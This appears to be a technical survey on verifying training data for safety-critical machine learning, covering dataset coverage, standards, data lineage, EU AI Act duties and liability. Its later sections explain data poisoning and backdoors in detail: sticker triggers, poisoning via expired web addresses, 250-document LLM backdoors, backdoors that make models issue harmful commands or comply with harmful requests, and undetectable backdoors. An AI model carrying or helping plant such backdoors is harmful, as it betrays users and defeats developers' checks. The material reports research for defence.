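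EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's full report, gives a more fundamental reason for the difficulty, which is that developers can measure completeness or representativeness objectively only if they know the exact extent and distribution of what the system will encounter. They can come close to knowing this for the drone system, whose inputs are a few numbers with known ranges, but not for a road camera, even with better software. Developers also cannot maximise coverage and representativeness together, because the model will not learn rare cases unless they are given more weight than they have in real life.

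The project recommends first using the ODD to specify the data, then using the trained model to find where the data are weak. If the damage detector keeps missing dents near rivets, for instance, the team can collect more pictures of them. This is sensible, but it uses up test data, as happened with the low-sun images in the runway example.

These findings leave a large role for expert judgement, but developers can make that judgement easier to review by listing the combinations they ruled out and why. An assessor could then challenge a specific reason, such as the claim that rain hides the sun. They couldn't do this if told only that experts found the dataset complete.

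### General data standards and safety analysis

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning in any industry. According to the entry for CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025* (2025), the European edition of Part 1, the other parts cover measures, requirements, governance, guidance on training data and visualisation. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality. It defines no detailed process, methods or metrics, according to the scope statement in *prSSH EN ISO/IEC 5259-3:2025* (2025) from DPS, the Albanian standards body. Part 5, published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025), helps an organisation's governing body oversee data quality management.

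Part 2 is the most relevant to verification because it contains the measures. The MLEAP team worked from a draft and found that its definitions of completeness and representativeness did not address high-dimensional data. The examples concerned single features, such as postal codes or the skin tone of people in images. Measures defined this way would suit the drone's table of numbers much better than the road camera's pictures.

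ISO/PAS 8800 starts from the hazard instead, with its safety analysis of the dataset. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine safety properties from the specification: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. They then apply four established methods of safety analysis to datasets. Each can be illustrated with a car that has to detect pedestrians at night:

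| Method | How engineers would use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data: no night images, fewer children than adults, wrong labels on cyclists | Takes much labour and depends on expert judgement |
| Fault tree analysis (FTA) | Start with a missed pedestrian and work back to possible causes in the data | The team must already know the hazard |
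| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Take each step, such as labelling, and ask how it could fail and with what effect | Can miss failures that interact |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Look for unsafe actions that arise from the whole system, such as failing to brake after street lighting changes | Produces many scenarios that are hard to rank |

The two approaches complement each other. A general quality measure might show that 3% of the images have no record of the weather. Safety analysis can show whether those images matter, for example because they include most of the night-time pedestrians. A company could use the ISO/IEC 5259 series to organise its data management and ISO/PAS 8800 to decide which defects are dangerous.

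Neither approach guarantees a good requirement. To show how conventional test methods apply to data, Abbaspour and colleagues use a requirement for at least 10,000 annotated images. They test it at the boundary, where 10,000 annotated images pass and 9,999 fail. Any assessor would get the same answer, which no one can guarantee for completeness, but 10,000 annotated frames of one empty street at noon would also pass.

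## How is training data traced to its source, and who answers for it?

A dataset can meet every requirement its developers wrote and still contain a mistake that nobody notices until the product is in use. The developers must then find out how the mistake got into the data and which models were trained on it. To do this, they need the data's lineage, which is a record of where the data came from and every change that people or software made to it before training.

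Data lineage restores part of the traceability that machine learning breaks. An auditor can trace a model to its training dataset, and each image in that dataset to a camera and a labeller, but still cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement.

### What a lineage record contains

This fictional record covers one batch of images in the stop-sign example:

| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
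|---|---|---|
| Source | Camera car 4, Leeds, 12 March | Shows which roads and weather the images represent |
| Licence | Company's own footage, for development and testing | Shows whether the company may use the images |
| Collector | Survey team north | Someone can answer questions about the camera |
| Labeller | Firm B, batch 17, labelling instructions version 2 | Links each label to the people and rules behind it |
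| Transformations | Faces blurred, then images cropped by script 1.8 | Lets someone repeat the processing |
| Version | Dataset version 7 | Separates this dataset from earlier and later ones |
| Hash | A 64-character code | Reveals any change to the files |
| Signature | The data manager's | Shows who approved this version |
| Models | Detector A | Shows where the data went |

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from the contents of a file. Changing even one pixel of an image changes its hash, so developers can compare hashes to find which files differ between two versions of a dataset. A matching hash shows only that a file is unchanged, so a file with a wrong label can still match. A digital signature ties the hash to the person who signed it and helps protect against deliberate tampering.

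A single record for the whole dataset would be cheaper to keep, but it would not distinguish batch 17 from the others.

### From one crash to every affected model

Suppose an automated car brakes too late for a stop sign half hidden behind a van and hits another car. Its log shows that it was running detector A, which drew a box around only the visible top half of the sign. Because the box was half the height it should have been, the car estimated that the sign was twice as far away as it was.

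The investigators look up detector A's training data, dataset version 7, which has 52,000 images, including 1,040 of half-hidden signs. They sort the 1,040 by labelling batch and recheck some from each. Most batches are fine, but batch 17 supplied 360 of the images, and in 340 of those the box leaves out the hidden part of the sign. According to the lineage record, Firm B's labellers were using version 2 of the instructions, which asked for "a box around the sign". Everyone else had version 3, which asked for a box around the whole sign, including any hidden part.

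The 340 wrong boxes make up 0.65% of the dataset. A random check of 300 labels would have turned up about two of them, which a reviewer could easily have taken for isolated mistakes.

Developers who find a faulty batch still need to test whether it caused the crash. They can correct the labels, retrain the network, and see whether it now draws its box around the whole sign. They should train several models with the original labels and several with the corrected ones, because results vary between training runs.

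The investigators also have to search in the other direction, from the batch to everything that used it:

| Item | Connection with batch 17 | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | Trained on it | Restrict or withdraw the detector, correct the labels and retrain |
| Detector B, for lorries | Started from detector A's weights | Test for the same error |
| Detector C, an older model still in use | Tested on other images from the batch, but not trained on it | Correct the test labels and repeat the test |
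| A model that labels images automatically | Trained on it, then labelled 20,000 new images | Recheck the new labels |
| Detector D | Trained on those 20,000 images | Treat it like detector A |

Detector D is the easiest to overlook, because its own dataset contains no image from batch 17. The company will find it only if the record names the automatic labeller as the source of D's labels and also lists the data that trained the labeller. Without any record, the company would have to suspect every model it had trained since it hired Firm B.

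### What standards and guidance ask for

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to trace each dataset unambiguously to its source data through every intermediate stage, and to show that each operation is reproducible. Its data quality requirements build on ED-76A, a EUROCAE standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases. Aviation has long experience of tracing such data through a chain of companies, although a runway's published coordinates are much easier to check than a million runway images.

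Some operations are easy to reproduce, such as cropping images with a script or filling gaps in a table by a fixed rule. Nobody can reproduce human labelling in this way, because the same person may draw a slightly different box the next day, but developers can keep the labels and instructions so that someone can rebuild the dataset from them. The generative AI that adds rain in Hawkins's example poses a similar problem unless the developers save its output. EASA's wording makes no exception for such steps, so an applicant would need to agree with EASA on what counts as reproducing them.

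The JARVIS project's *JARVIS D 5.4 Whitepaper on Dataset Creation* (2026) draws on experience with digital assistants for aircraft, air traffic control and airports. It treats traceability as something to maintain throughout a dataset's life, and emphasises version control and governance.

In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published general provenance standards for data that businesses buy and share. Each dataset comes with a standard description of its origin, how and when it was produced, its licence, any consent, and its intended use. In aviation, the European Cockpit Association says in Halldale's article that companies should use data from pilots only with the pilots' specific collective consent. If pilots withdrew that consent, a company would have to run the same forward search as for batch 17.

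In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published guidance on securing the data that organisations use to train and run AI. They recommend tracking provenance in a signed log that lets users add entries but not change old ones. They also recommend checking hashes whenever data move, and having whoever revises a dataset sign the new version.

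A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts in a product. Software companies use these lists to find every product that contains a faulty library. The two main formats now also cover AI. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, can record that a model was "trained on" or "tested on" a particular dataset. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, can list models and datasets and name the data's owners, stewards and custodians.

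| Document | What it contributes | What it could miss in the batch 17 case |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper | A reproducible trace from dataset to source | No common format, so a search across several companies would be slow |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Origin, licence, consent and intended use | Which labelling instructions applied to which images |
| NSA and CISA guidance | A signed history of changes | Honest mistakes that an authorised person signs |
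| SPDX | Links from datasets to the models trained or tested on them | Single batches, unless the company lists each one |
| CycloneDX | A list of models and datasets, with named data owners | Single batches, unless the company lists each one |

A company could reasonably use EASA's requirement to decide how far back to trace its data and a bill of materials to store the links. It would still have to check that the entries are true, since a labelling firm could use version 2 of the instructions but record version 3.

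### Where does the trace start?

EASA lets applicants who use data from outside their company "restrict the stage in the pipeline considered as the origin", but they must then explain how others managed the data before that stage.

Suppose the company with the runway camera buys 10,000 labelled images. The supplier has filmed the approaches, picked frames from the video, cropped them and hired people to mark the runway. If the company, as the applicant, defines the delivered package as the data's origin, it must give EASA a reproducible trace from delivery onwards but only has to explain the supplier's earlier steps.

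There is a good case for this allowance. No applicant could trace a national weather service's data to every thermometer, and such a service has its own quality controls. If EASA required a full trace, companies might have to collect all their data themselves and would probably cover fewer conditions.

Many of the worst data errors happen before delivery. If the supplier's labellers make a mistake, the applicant can find which of its own models used the package, but not which images in other packages the same people labelled. Missing details can also undermine the tests. If the supplier has removed the flight numbers, the applicant cannot keep all the frames from one approach in the same set.

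EASA does not limit how late in the data's history the origin may be. It generally expects stricter data quality requirements at higher assurance levels, but does not apply this to the choice of origin. A sensible rule would be to accept a later origin only if the applicant can check for itself anything the earlier steps might have damaged. For instance, the applicant can relabel a sample of images to check the labels, but it cannot recover a lost flight number, so the purchase contract should require the supplier to keep flight numbers.

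Audits of public datasets show that records of where their data came from can be unreliable. In 2023 Shayne Longpre and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins and found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of them. Over 50% of the licences the sites did give were wrong. A 2024 audit by the same initiative covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had a restrictive licence, but more than 80% of the source material in widely used ones was barred from commercial use. Anyone who traced the data only as far as the published dataset would have missed most of those restrictions.

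Popular datasets tend to have more complete documentation. Xinyu Yang and colleagues examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on the hosting site Hugging Face in 2024. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. A complete description can still be wrong. Audits of public datasets also reveal little about how well car and aircraft makers document their private ones.

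### Names, decisions and reviews

Lineage shows that Firm B used old instructions, but not who was responsible for sending the new ones. To establish that, each stage of the work needs a named owner, a written decision and a review by somebody else.

In 2021 Ben Hutchinson and colleagues at Google proposed borrowing these habits from software engineering. They argued that developers often treat datasets as something they simply find, although people make consequential choices at every step. They divided dataset development into five stages, each with its own document:

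| Stage | Document | A decision it might record for stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements specification | Each box must enclose the whole sign |
| Design | Design document | Firm B will label the half-hidden signs |
| Implementation | Implementation diary | Labellers switch to version 3 of the instructions on 3 May |
| Testing | Testing report | Reviewers accept batch 17 after checking a sample |
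| Maintenance | Maintenance plan | The data manager corrects wrong labels and tells every team that uses them |

The implementation diary, the most unusual of these, is like a scientist's notebook, where people record small choices while they still remember the reasons for them. If the owner had noted the switch to version 3 there, and the reviewer of batch 17 had compared the dates, they could have caught the mistake before training.

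In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet answers more than fifty questions about why a dataset exists, what is in it, how people collected and labelled it, and who maintains it. This helps a buyer decide whether the dataset suits a purpose. A safety project also needs Hutchinson's documents, which help an investigator find out why the dataset turned out as it did.

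Filling in the forms takes time, and busy teams may leave it until after the work is done. Fear of blame is a harder problem, and it is the reason the SMIRK safety case lacks most of its record of contributors. A company can reduce that fear by accepting legal responsibility and using the contributors' names to learn what went wrong, but it cannot promise that a court will never read them.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

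The EU's AI Act requires some of these practices for "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current text. The Act places most duties on the provider, usually the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires practices for managing the origin, collection, labelling and cleaning of data. The datasets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with as few errors and gaps as possible. Article 17 requires a quality management system that covers data from acquisition to retention and includes an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. This comes close to requiring a named owner for each stage, but it does not require naming the person responsible for each decision.

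The provider must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, including datasheets on where the data came from and how people labelled them. This duty doesn't cover the images themselves, so an investigator in year nine could find a record of a batch of images but be unable to recheck its labels.

None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities were late. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The dates now depend on the product:

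| Use of the AI system | How the data duties apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in critical infrastructure, such as water supply | Articles 10, 17 and 25 apply directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in a medical device or lift | Articles 10, 17 and 25 apply directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in machinery | New requirements under the Machinery Regulation, reflecting Articles 10 and 17 | By 2 August 2028 |
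| Aircraft and air traffic systems | Aviation rules that take Article 10 into account | No fixed date |
| Road vehicles | Vehicle rules that take Article 10 into account | No fixed date |

These articles therefore do not apply directly to the runway camera, the stop-sign detector or the network that stops a factory press. The European Parliament and Council want machinery to have a consistent level of protection, but their list of provisions to carry over omits Article 25, which deals with suppliers. In aviation, EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 10 but not Articles 17 and 25. Approved aircraft design organisations must already show how they accept subcontractors' work, which partly fills the gap. EASA says parts of the accountability questions in the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI are outside its remit.

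A company that lawfully sells even one unit before the deadline can also keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. So a medical scanner could stay on sale long after August 2028 without anyone having checked its training data against Article 10.

### The European dataset standard

Article 10 gives no figure for "sufficiently representative", so much depends on the standards. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to DIN's project entry, the draft standard for datasets, prEN 18284, will contain requirements for creating and managing datasets, along with metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

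Davenport (2025), who leads the working group writing the draft, described its structure as of June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The draft has separate chapters for raw data and annotations, which suits a case like batch 17, where the pictures were fine and only the boxes were wrong. Other chapters cover dataset governance, release, maintenance and retirement. Davenport asked for more help with governance and the dataset life cycle in particular, which suggests that the parts on accountability were among the least settled.

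A published technical report surveys the field. iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* describes the report as a framework of information and common terms, so it gives assessors a shared vocabulary but sets no threshold for passing a system. A separate draft, prEN 18286, covers Article 17. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that "quality" in the draft means compliance with the whole Act. National standards bodies began collecting public comments on the draft on 30 October 2025.

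### Supplier, labeller, developer or deployer?

Suppose a lift's doors rely on a neural network to detect people in the doorway. An AI company trained the network on images from a dataset supplier, and a labelling firm marked the people in them. The labellers missed most of the wheelchair users in the images, and the doors later close on a wheelchair user.

Under the AI Act, the lift maker is the provider if it sells the network as part of the lift under its own name. It must then meet the data duties even though it never saw the images. If it learns that the system does not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. The lift maker needs information from the AI company to meet these duties, and Article 25 requires the two companies to have a written agreement on information, technical access and other help.

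Article 25 covers suppliers of models, tools, services, components and processes. Labelling is presumably a service, but the article does not mention labelling or datasets. It also does not address subcontractors that deal only with the AI company. A cautious lift maker would therefore require the AI company to pass the same terms down the supply chain, including access to labelling records and notice of any error the labellers find later.

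The article exempts most tools and components released under a free and open-source licence. A developer who downloads a free dataset may therefore have to investigate its history alone. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. Their developers must also publish summaries of their training data, and CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for existing models, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover. According to PYMNTS, the template for these summaries includes lists of the public and private datasets used. Such lists would help someone check whether a model was trained on a particular dataset, but would hardly help someone find one bad batch of data.

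The building's owner is the deployer. It must follow the instructions, monitor the lift, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it moved the camera to a bad angle, it could share the blame for the result. But it does not answer for the training data unless it becomes a provider itself, for example by substantially modifying the system.

The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, rather than the AI Act, sets out who must compensate an injured person. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove that anyone was careless. If several companies are liable, the person can claim the full amount from any of them.

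| Party | Duty under the AI Act | Liability to the injured person under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Lift maker | All the provider's duties | Liable for a defective lift |
| AI company | Written agreement with the lift maker | Liable if the network is a defective component |
| Labelling firm | Probably a written agreement, as a service supplier | Unclear |
| Dataset supplier | Possibly a written agreement, unless it is exempt as open source | Unclear |
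| Building owner | Correct use, monitoring and suitable input data | Normally none, unless it substantially modifies the lift |

The liability of the labeller and the dataset supplier is unclear because the directive covers components, including intangible ones, but does not treat information as a product. Labels shape the network's weights without being part of the finished lift, so a court could treat them as a component of the software or as information. Even if they count as a component, their maker can escape liability when the defect comes from the product manufacturer's instructions. The injured person will therefore usually claim against the lift maker or the AI company, which can then try to recover the money under their contracts. Whether they succeed may depend on which version of the labelling instructions the labelling firm received.

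Poor records can also hurt the lift maker in court. A judge can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive requires a company to disclose only evidence it has, which could favour a company that never recorded its data's lineage over one that kept a damaging record. A second presumption narrows this loophole, because the court also presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. From August 2028, a lift maker with no account of its training data would probably be in breach of Article 10. The same argument will not apply to cars or aircraft until the rules for those industries contain an equivalent duty.

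## How can poisoned data pass ordinary verification?

The wrong boxes in batch 17 came from an honest mistake. They affected nearly every half-hidden sign in the batch, so a separate test on such signs could have exposed the error. Someone who alters training data on purpose can choose the situation in which the model will fail, and will naturally pick one that nobody tests.

### Three kinds of poisoning

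The crudest kind of data poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on all kinds of input. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) mixed gibberish into the training text of language models and measured the damage on clean text. Developers who test on clean data would see the same damage, so ordinary verification has a good chance of catching this kind of poisoning, even if it doesn't reveal the cause.

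An attacker can instead target one input, such as a photograph that they want the model to misclassify. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues simulated this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) by replacing 1,000 images in a dataset of about 400 million. In 60% of attempts, the trained model put the chosen photograph in the intended class. A test set is very unlikely to contain that photograph, so the test score would hardly change.

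A backdoor is more useful to an attacker because it works on many inputs. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a certain sticker that the attacker can put on any stop sign.

### How a model learns a trigger

If a few training examples combine a distinctive mark with a wrong label, the model can fit them by giving the mark a large weight. The mark appears nowhere else in the data, so this weight causes no errors on the other examples, and nothing in training reduces it.

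Suppose the last step of a sign classifier computes a score:

*s* = −4*a* + 4*b* + 10*t*

Here *a* is 1 if the image shows a red octagon, *b* is 1 if it shows a white sign with a number, and *t* is 1 if there is a yellow sticker. Otherwise each is 0. The classifier answers "speed limit" if the score *s* is positive and "stop" if it is negative. It classifies both clean signs correctly, because a clean stop sign scores −4 and a clean speed-limit sign scores 4. A stop sign with the sticker scores −4 + 10 = 6, so the classifier calls it a speed limit. On every image without a sticker, the last term is 0, so the classifier gives the same answers as one with no backdoor.

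In conventional code, the same backdoor would probably be a separate branch, such as `if sticker then sign := speed_limit;`. Tests written from the requirements would never run the assignment, and structural coverage analysis would flag it. In the classifier, as in the oil-light network, a single test uses every weight, including those that implement the backdoor.

### The BadNets stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the classic demonstration. They used a dataset of 8,612 images of American road signs, sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. To the training images they added altered copies in which a stop sign had a small sticker and the label "speed limit". They made three such models, each with a different sticker:

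| Model | Average accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not measured |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The model with the flower backdoor was slightly more accurate on average than the model without a backdoor, so no customer would have rejected it for poor accuracy. The team also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored model classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

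The backdoors made all three models worse at recognising clean speed-limit signs, by 12 percentage points in the bomb model. Testers who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop, but they would probably have concluded that the model needed more pictures of speed-limit signs. They would have had no reason to suspect the stop signs.

Gu and colleagues assumed the attacker was an outside company that trains the model and can change the training settings as well as the data. An attacker who can only add images to a dataset has less control.

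### Why tests written from requirements miss it

None of Hawkins's requirements for the stop-sign detector mentions a small yellow square sticker. A stop sign with that sticker counts as slightly obscured, and the test set may already have thousands of such signs without it, all of which the model classifies correctly. Pair coverage does not help, because it combines only the conditions engineers listed.

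Testers could add their own stickers, and a few plain coloured ones might well trigger the yellow-square backdoor. But an attacker can choose a less obvious pattern. A sticker made of 16 small squares, each in one of eight colours, has 8¹⁶ (about 280 trillion) possible designs.

A test set from the same poisoned source as the training data can make the backdoor look like an improvement. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images show a stop sign with a sticker on it, falsely labeled "speed limit". Two models each get 8,910 of the other 9,900 images right, or 90%. The clean model reads all 100 stickered signs as stop signs. These answers all count as wrong, so it scores 89.1%. The poisoned model gives the false label for 90 of the signs and scores 90.0%, so the developers would choose it. Keeping the training and test sets separate, with no image in both, would not prevent this, because both sets come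 from the same supplier.

### How much poisoned data does an attacker need?

Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get altered images into a large public dataset. Organisations often publish such datasets as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some addresses expire, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of captioned images, for $60. That share is about 40,000 images, 40 times as many as their simulated attack used. They also described a route through Wikipedia. Its editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but the site's bulk copies, which many developers train on, can permanently preserve a false edit that is present when the copy is made.

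A car maker that records its own road footage avoids both routes for those images. It may still be exposed through the general-purpose vision models that companies now use to label and check driving data, since developers often train such models on images from the web.

A team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether larger models are harder to poison (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models would be harder to attack because developers normally train them on more text. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models more text and mixed in 100, 250 or 500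 poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The table compares 250 documents with the 0.1% that earlier experiments had assumed, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words) per poisoned document:

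| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | About 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | About 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | About 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Data quality requirements usually set a maximum percentage of faulty items, which can let this kind of attack through. A limit of 0.1% would allow 600 times as many poisoned documents as the attack on the largest model needed. Random checks would not help much. If clean and poisoned documents are about the same length, a reviewer who read 10,000 random documents from that model's training data would have less than a 2% chance of finding a poisoned one.

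Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The models also behaved normally when the prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger, so a tester whose guess was close would not have found the backdoor.

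### What the 250-document study leaves open

The number 250 applies to one simple behaviour. Anthropic says the experiments covered "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". It adds, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *LLMs can be poisoned*, that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for still larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code. The study did not include vision models, so it gives no figure for a stop-sign detector. It also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages, in which developers turn a raw language model into a useful and safe assistant. When Souly and colleagues continued the first stage on only clean text, one of their backdoors slowly weakened.

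Three studies from 2026 address the later stages, and their results conflict. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, in which the model issues a harmful command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text and kept all later training clean. The backdoor survived in their largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. That model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% or 92.7% of the test prompts, depending on the type of trigger. It averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, still ten times the number in the earlier study, the weaker trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, so complex behaviours may need far more poison than gibberish does.

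In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, a later round of clean training, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, did deactivate a backdoor. Before that round, poisoning 2% of the examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests had made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. The same kind of training had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' backdoor, so developers can't assume that later clean training will undo the effects of poisoned data.

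In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used stored copies of web pages to simulate poisoning training text through comments. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, the text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters, so poison would get through from about 0.13% of all pages. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible only with automated posting. The planted comments favoured one company over a competitor, and they shifted the models' preferences. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, so the effect of size seems to depend on what the attacker wants the model to do.

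### Backdoors that no practical test can find

The tests described so far miss a backdoor because nobody knows what to look for. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would also escape any practical test designed to find them. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

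"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two main ways for a dishonest trainer to hide a backdoor in a model. The first uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the model, and a valid signature in the input overrides the normal answer. Finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature. This method works with any model, and no feasible amount of testing will reveal it, but an expert who examines the network itself might notice the added check.

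The second construction withstands even that examination. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that set some of the network's weights. Someone with all the weights and training data still cannot tell the result from an honestly trained model in any reasonable time. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems about lattices, on which some modern encryption relies, are too hard to solve. It covers a simple type of network with a single hidden layer, and it is not yet known whether the same can be done with the deep networks in cars and aircraft.

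These results matter most where a manufacturer buys a trained model from a supplier it does not fully trust. EASA asks for evidence that the training is reproducible, but repeating it with the supplier's own random numbers would reproduce the backdoor too. Robustness tests can also miss a backdoor, because a model can look exactly like a robust one even though a small, secret change to any input would alter its answer.

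Some protection remains possible, according to Goldwasser and colleagues. A customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. The customer could also add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, which blocks small triggers but requires a known limit on their size. Training the model further is less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build a network that such training does not change at all.

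*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. If ordinary training can learn the rule from, say, 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. An attacker limited to this kind of poisoning therefore can't hide the rule behind a secret key the way a dishonest trainer can.

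However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a car maker that has never seen the yellow sticker misused has none. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the trigger rule from detecting that a model has a backdoor, and the proof covers only reconstruction.

### Real incidents

There is little public evidence of real attacks. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used expired web addresses to poison two image datasets. About 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed since the dataset's release, so a changed image is not suspicious in itself. They checked a few thousand of the sites involved and found nothing malicious.

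Organised groups are trying to corrupt AI systems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who hope to make chatbots useless, which would be the crude kind of poisoning that lowers accuracy. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit forum about poisoning AI with 46,000 followers. It also reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. An AI search tool can pick up a false claim from a web page when it answers, so this case does not show that anyone changed a model through its training data.

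The lack of confirmed backdoors is only weak evidence that nobody has planted one. The search of the image datasets could detect only one method of attack, and a company whose model had a working backdoor would see normal test results until someone used the trigger.

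## Which defences against poisoned data can an assurance process rely on?

No known defence stops every kind of poisoning. Defences that control where the data come from are the most dependable, because an assessor can check them without knowing what the attacker intended. Filters and detectors catch many published attacks but tend to fail against an attacker who knows how they work. Training many models on separate parts of the data gives a mathematical guarantee, but so far only against small amounts of poisoned data, and it usually reduces accuracy.

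### Keeping poison out

The simplest defence is to limit who can add to or change the data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes three real attacks in NIST AI 100-2, its catalogue of machine-learning attacks and defences. In all three, strangers could supply data to a model that kept learning after its release. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Others uploaded slightly varied ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that it would misclassify that ransomware.

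EASA and the draft aviation standard exclude models that learn in service, which prevents attackers from poisoning a model through the data it receives in operation. A car maker partly reopens this route when it collects images from customers' cars and retrains on them. Restricting data sources has limits too. A company that trusts only its own footage will probably cover fewer roads and weather conditions, and it is still exposed to dishonest labellers who have legitimate access.

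After collecting the data, developers can freeze a version of the dataset, hash every file and sign the list of hashes, so that any later swap can be detected. This takes little effort when the company stores the files itself, but is less practical for datasets that exist only as lists of web addresses. Hashes would expose the swapped images in the expired-address attack that Carlini and colleagues described, but so many other images had changed since the dataset's release that a strict check would reject nearly half of it.

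Hashes and signatures do not help if the data were already poisoned when someone signed them. Suppose a supplier delivers 50 images of stop signs with yellow stickers, all labelled "speed limit", and the data manager signs the delivery. Every later hash or signature check will pass, because the data have not changed since they were signed.

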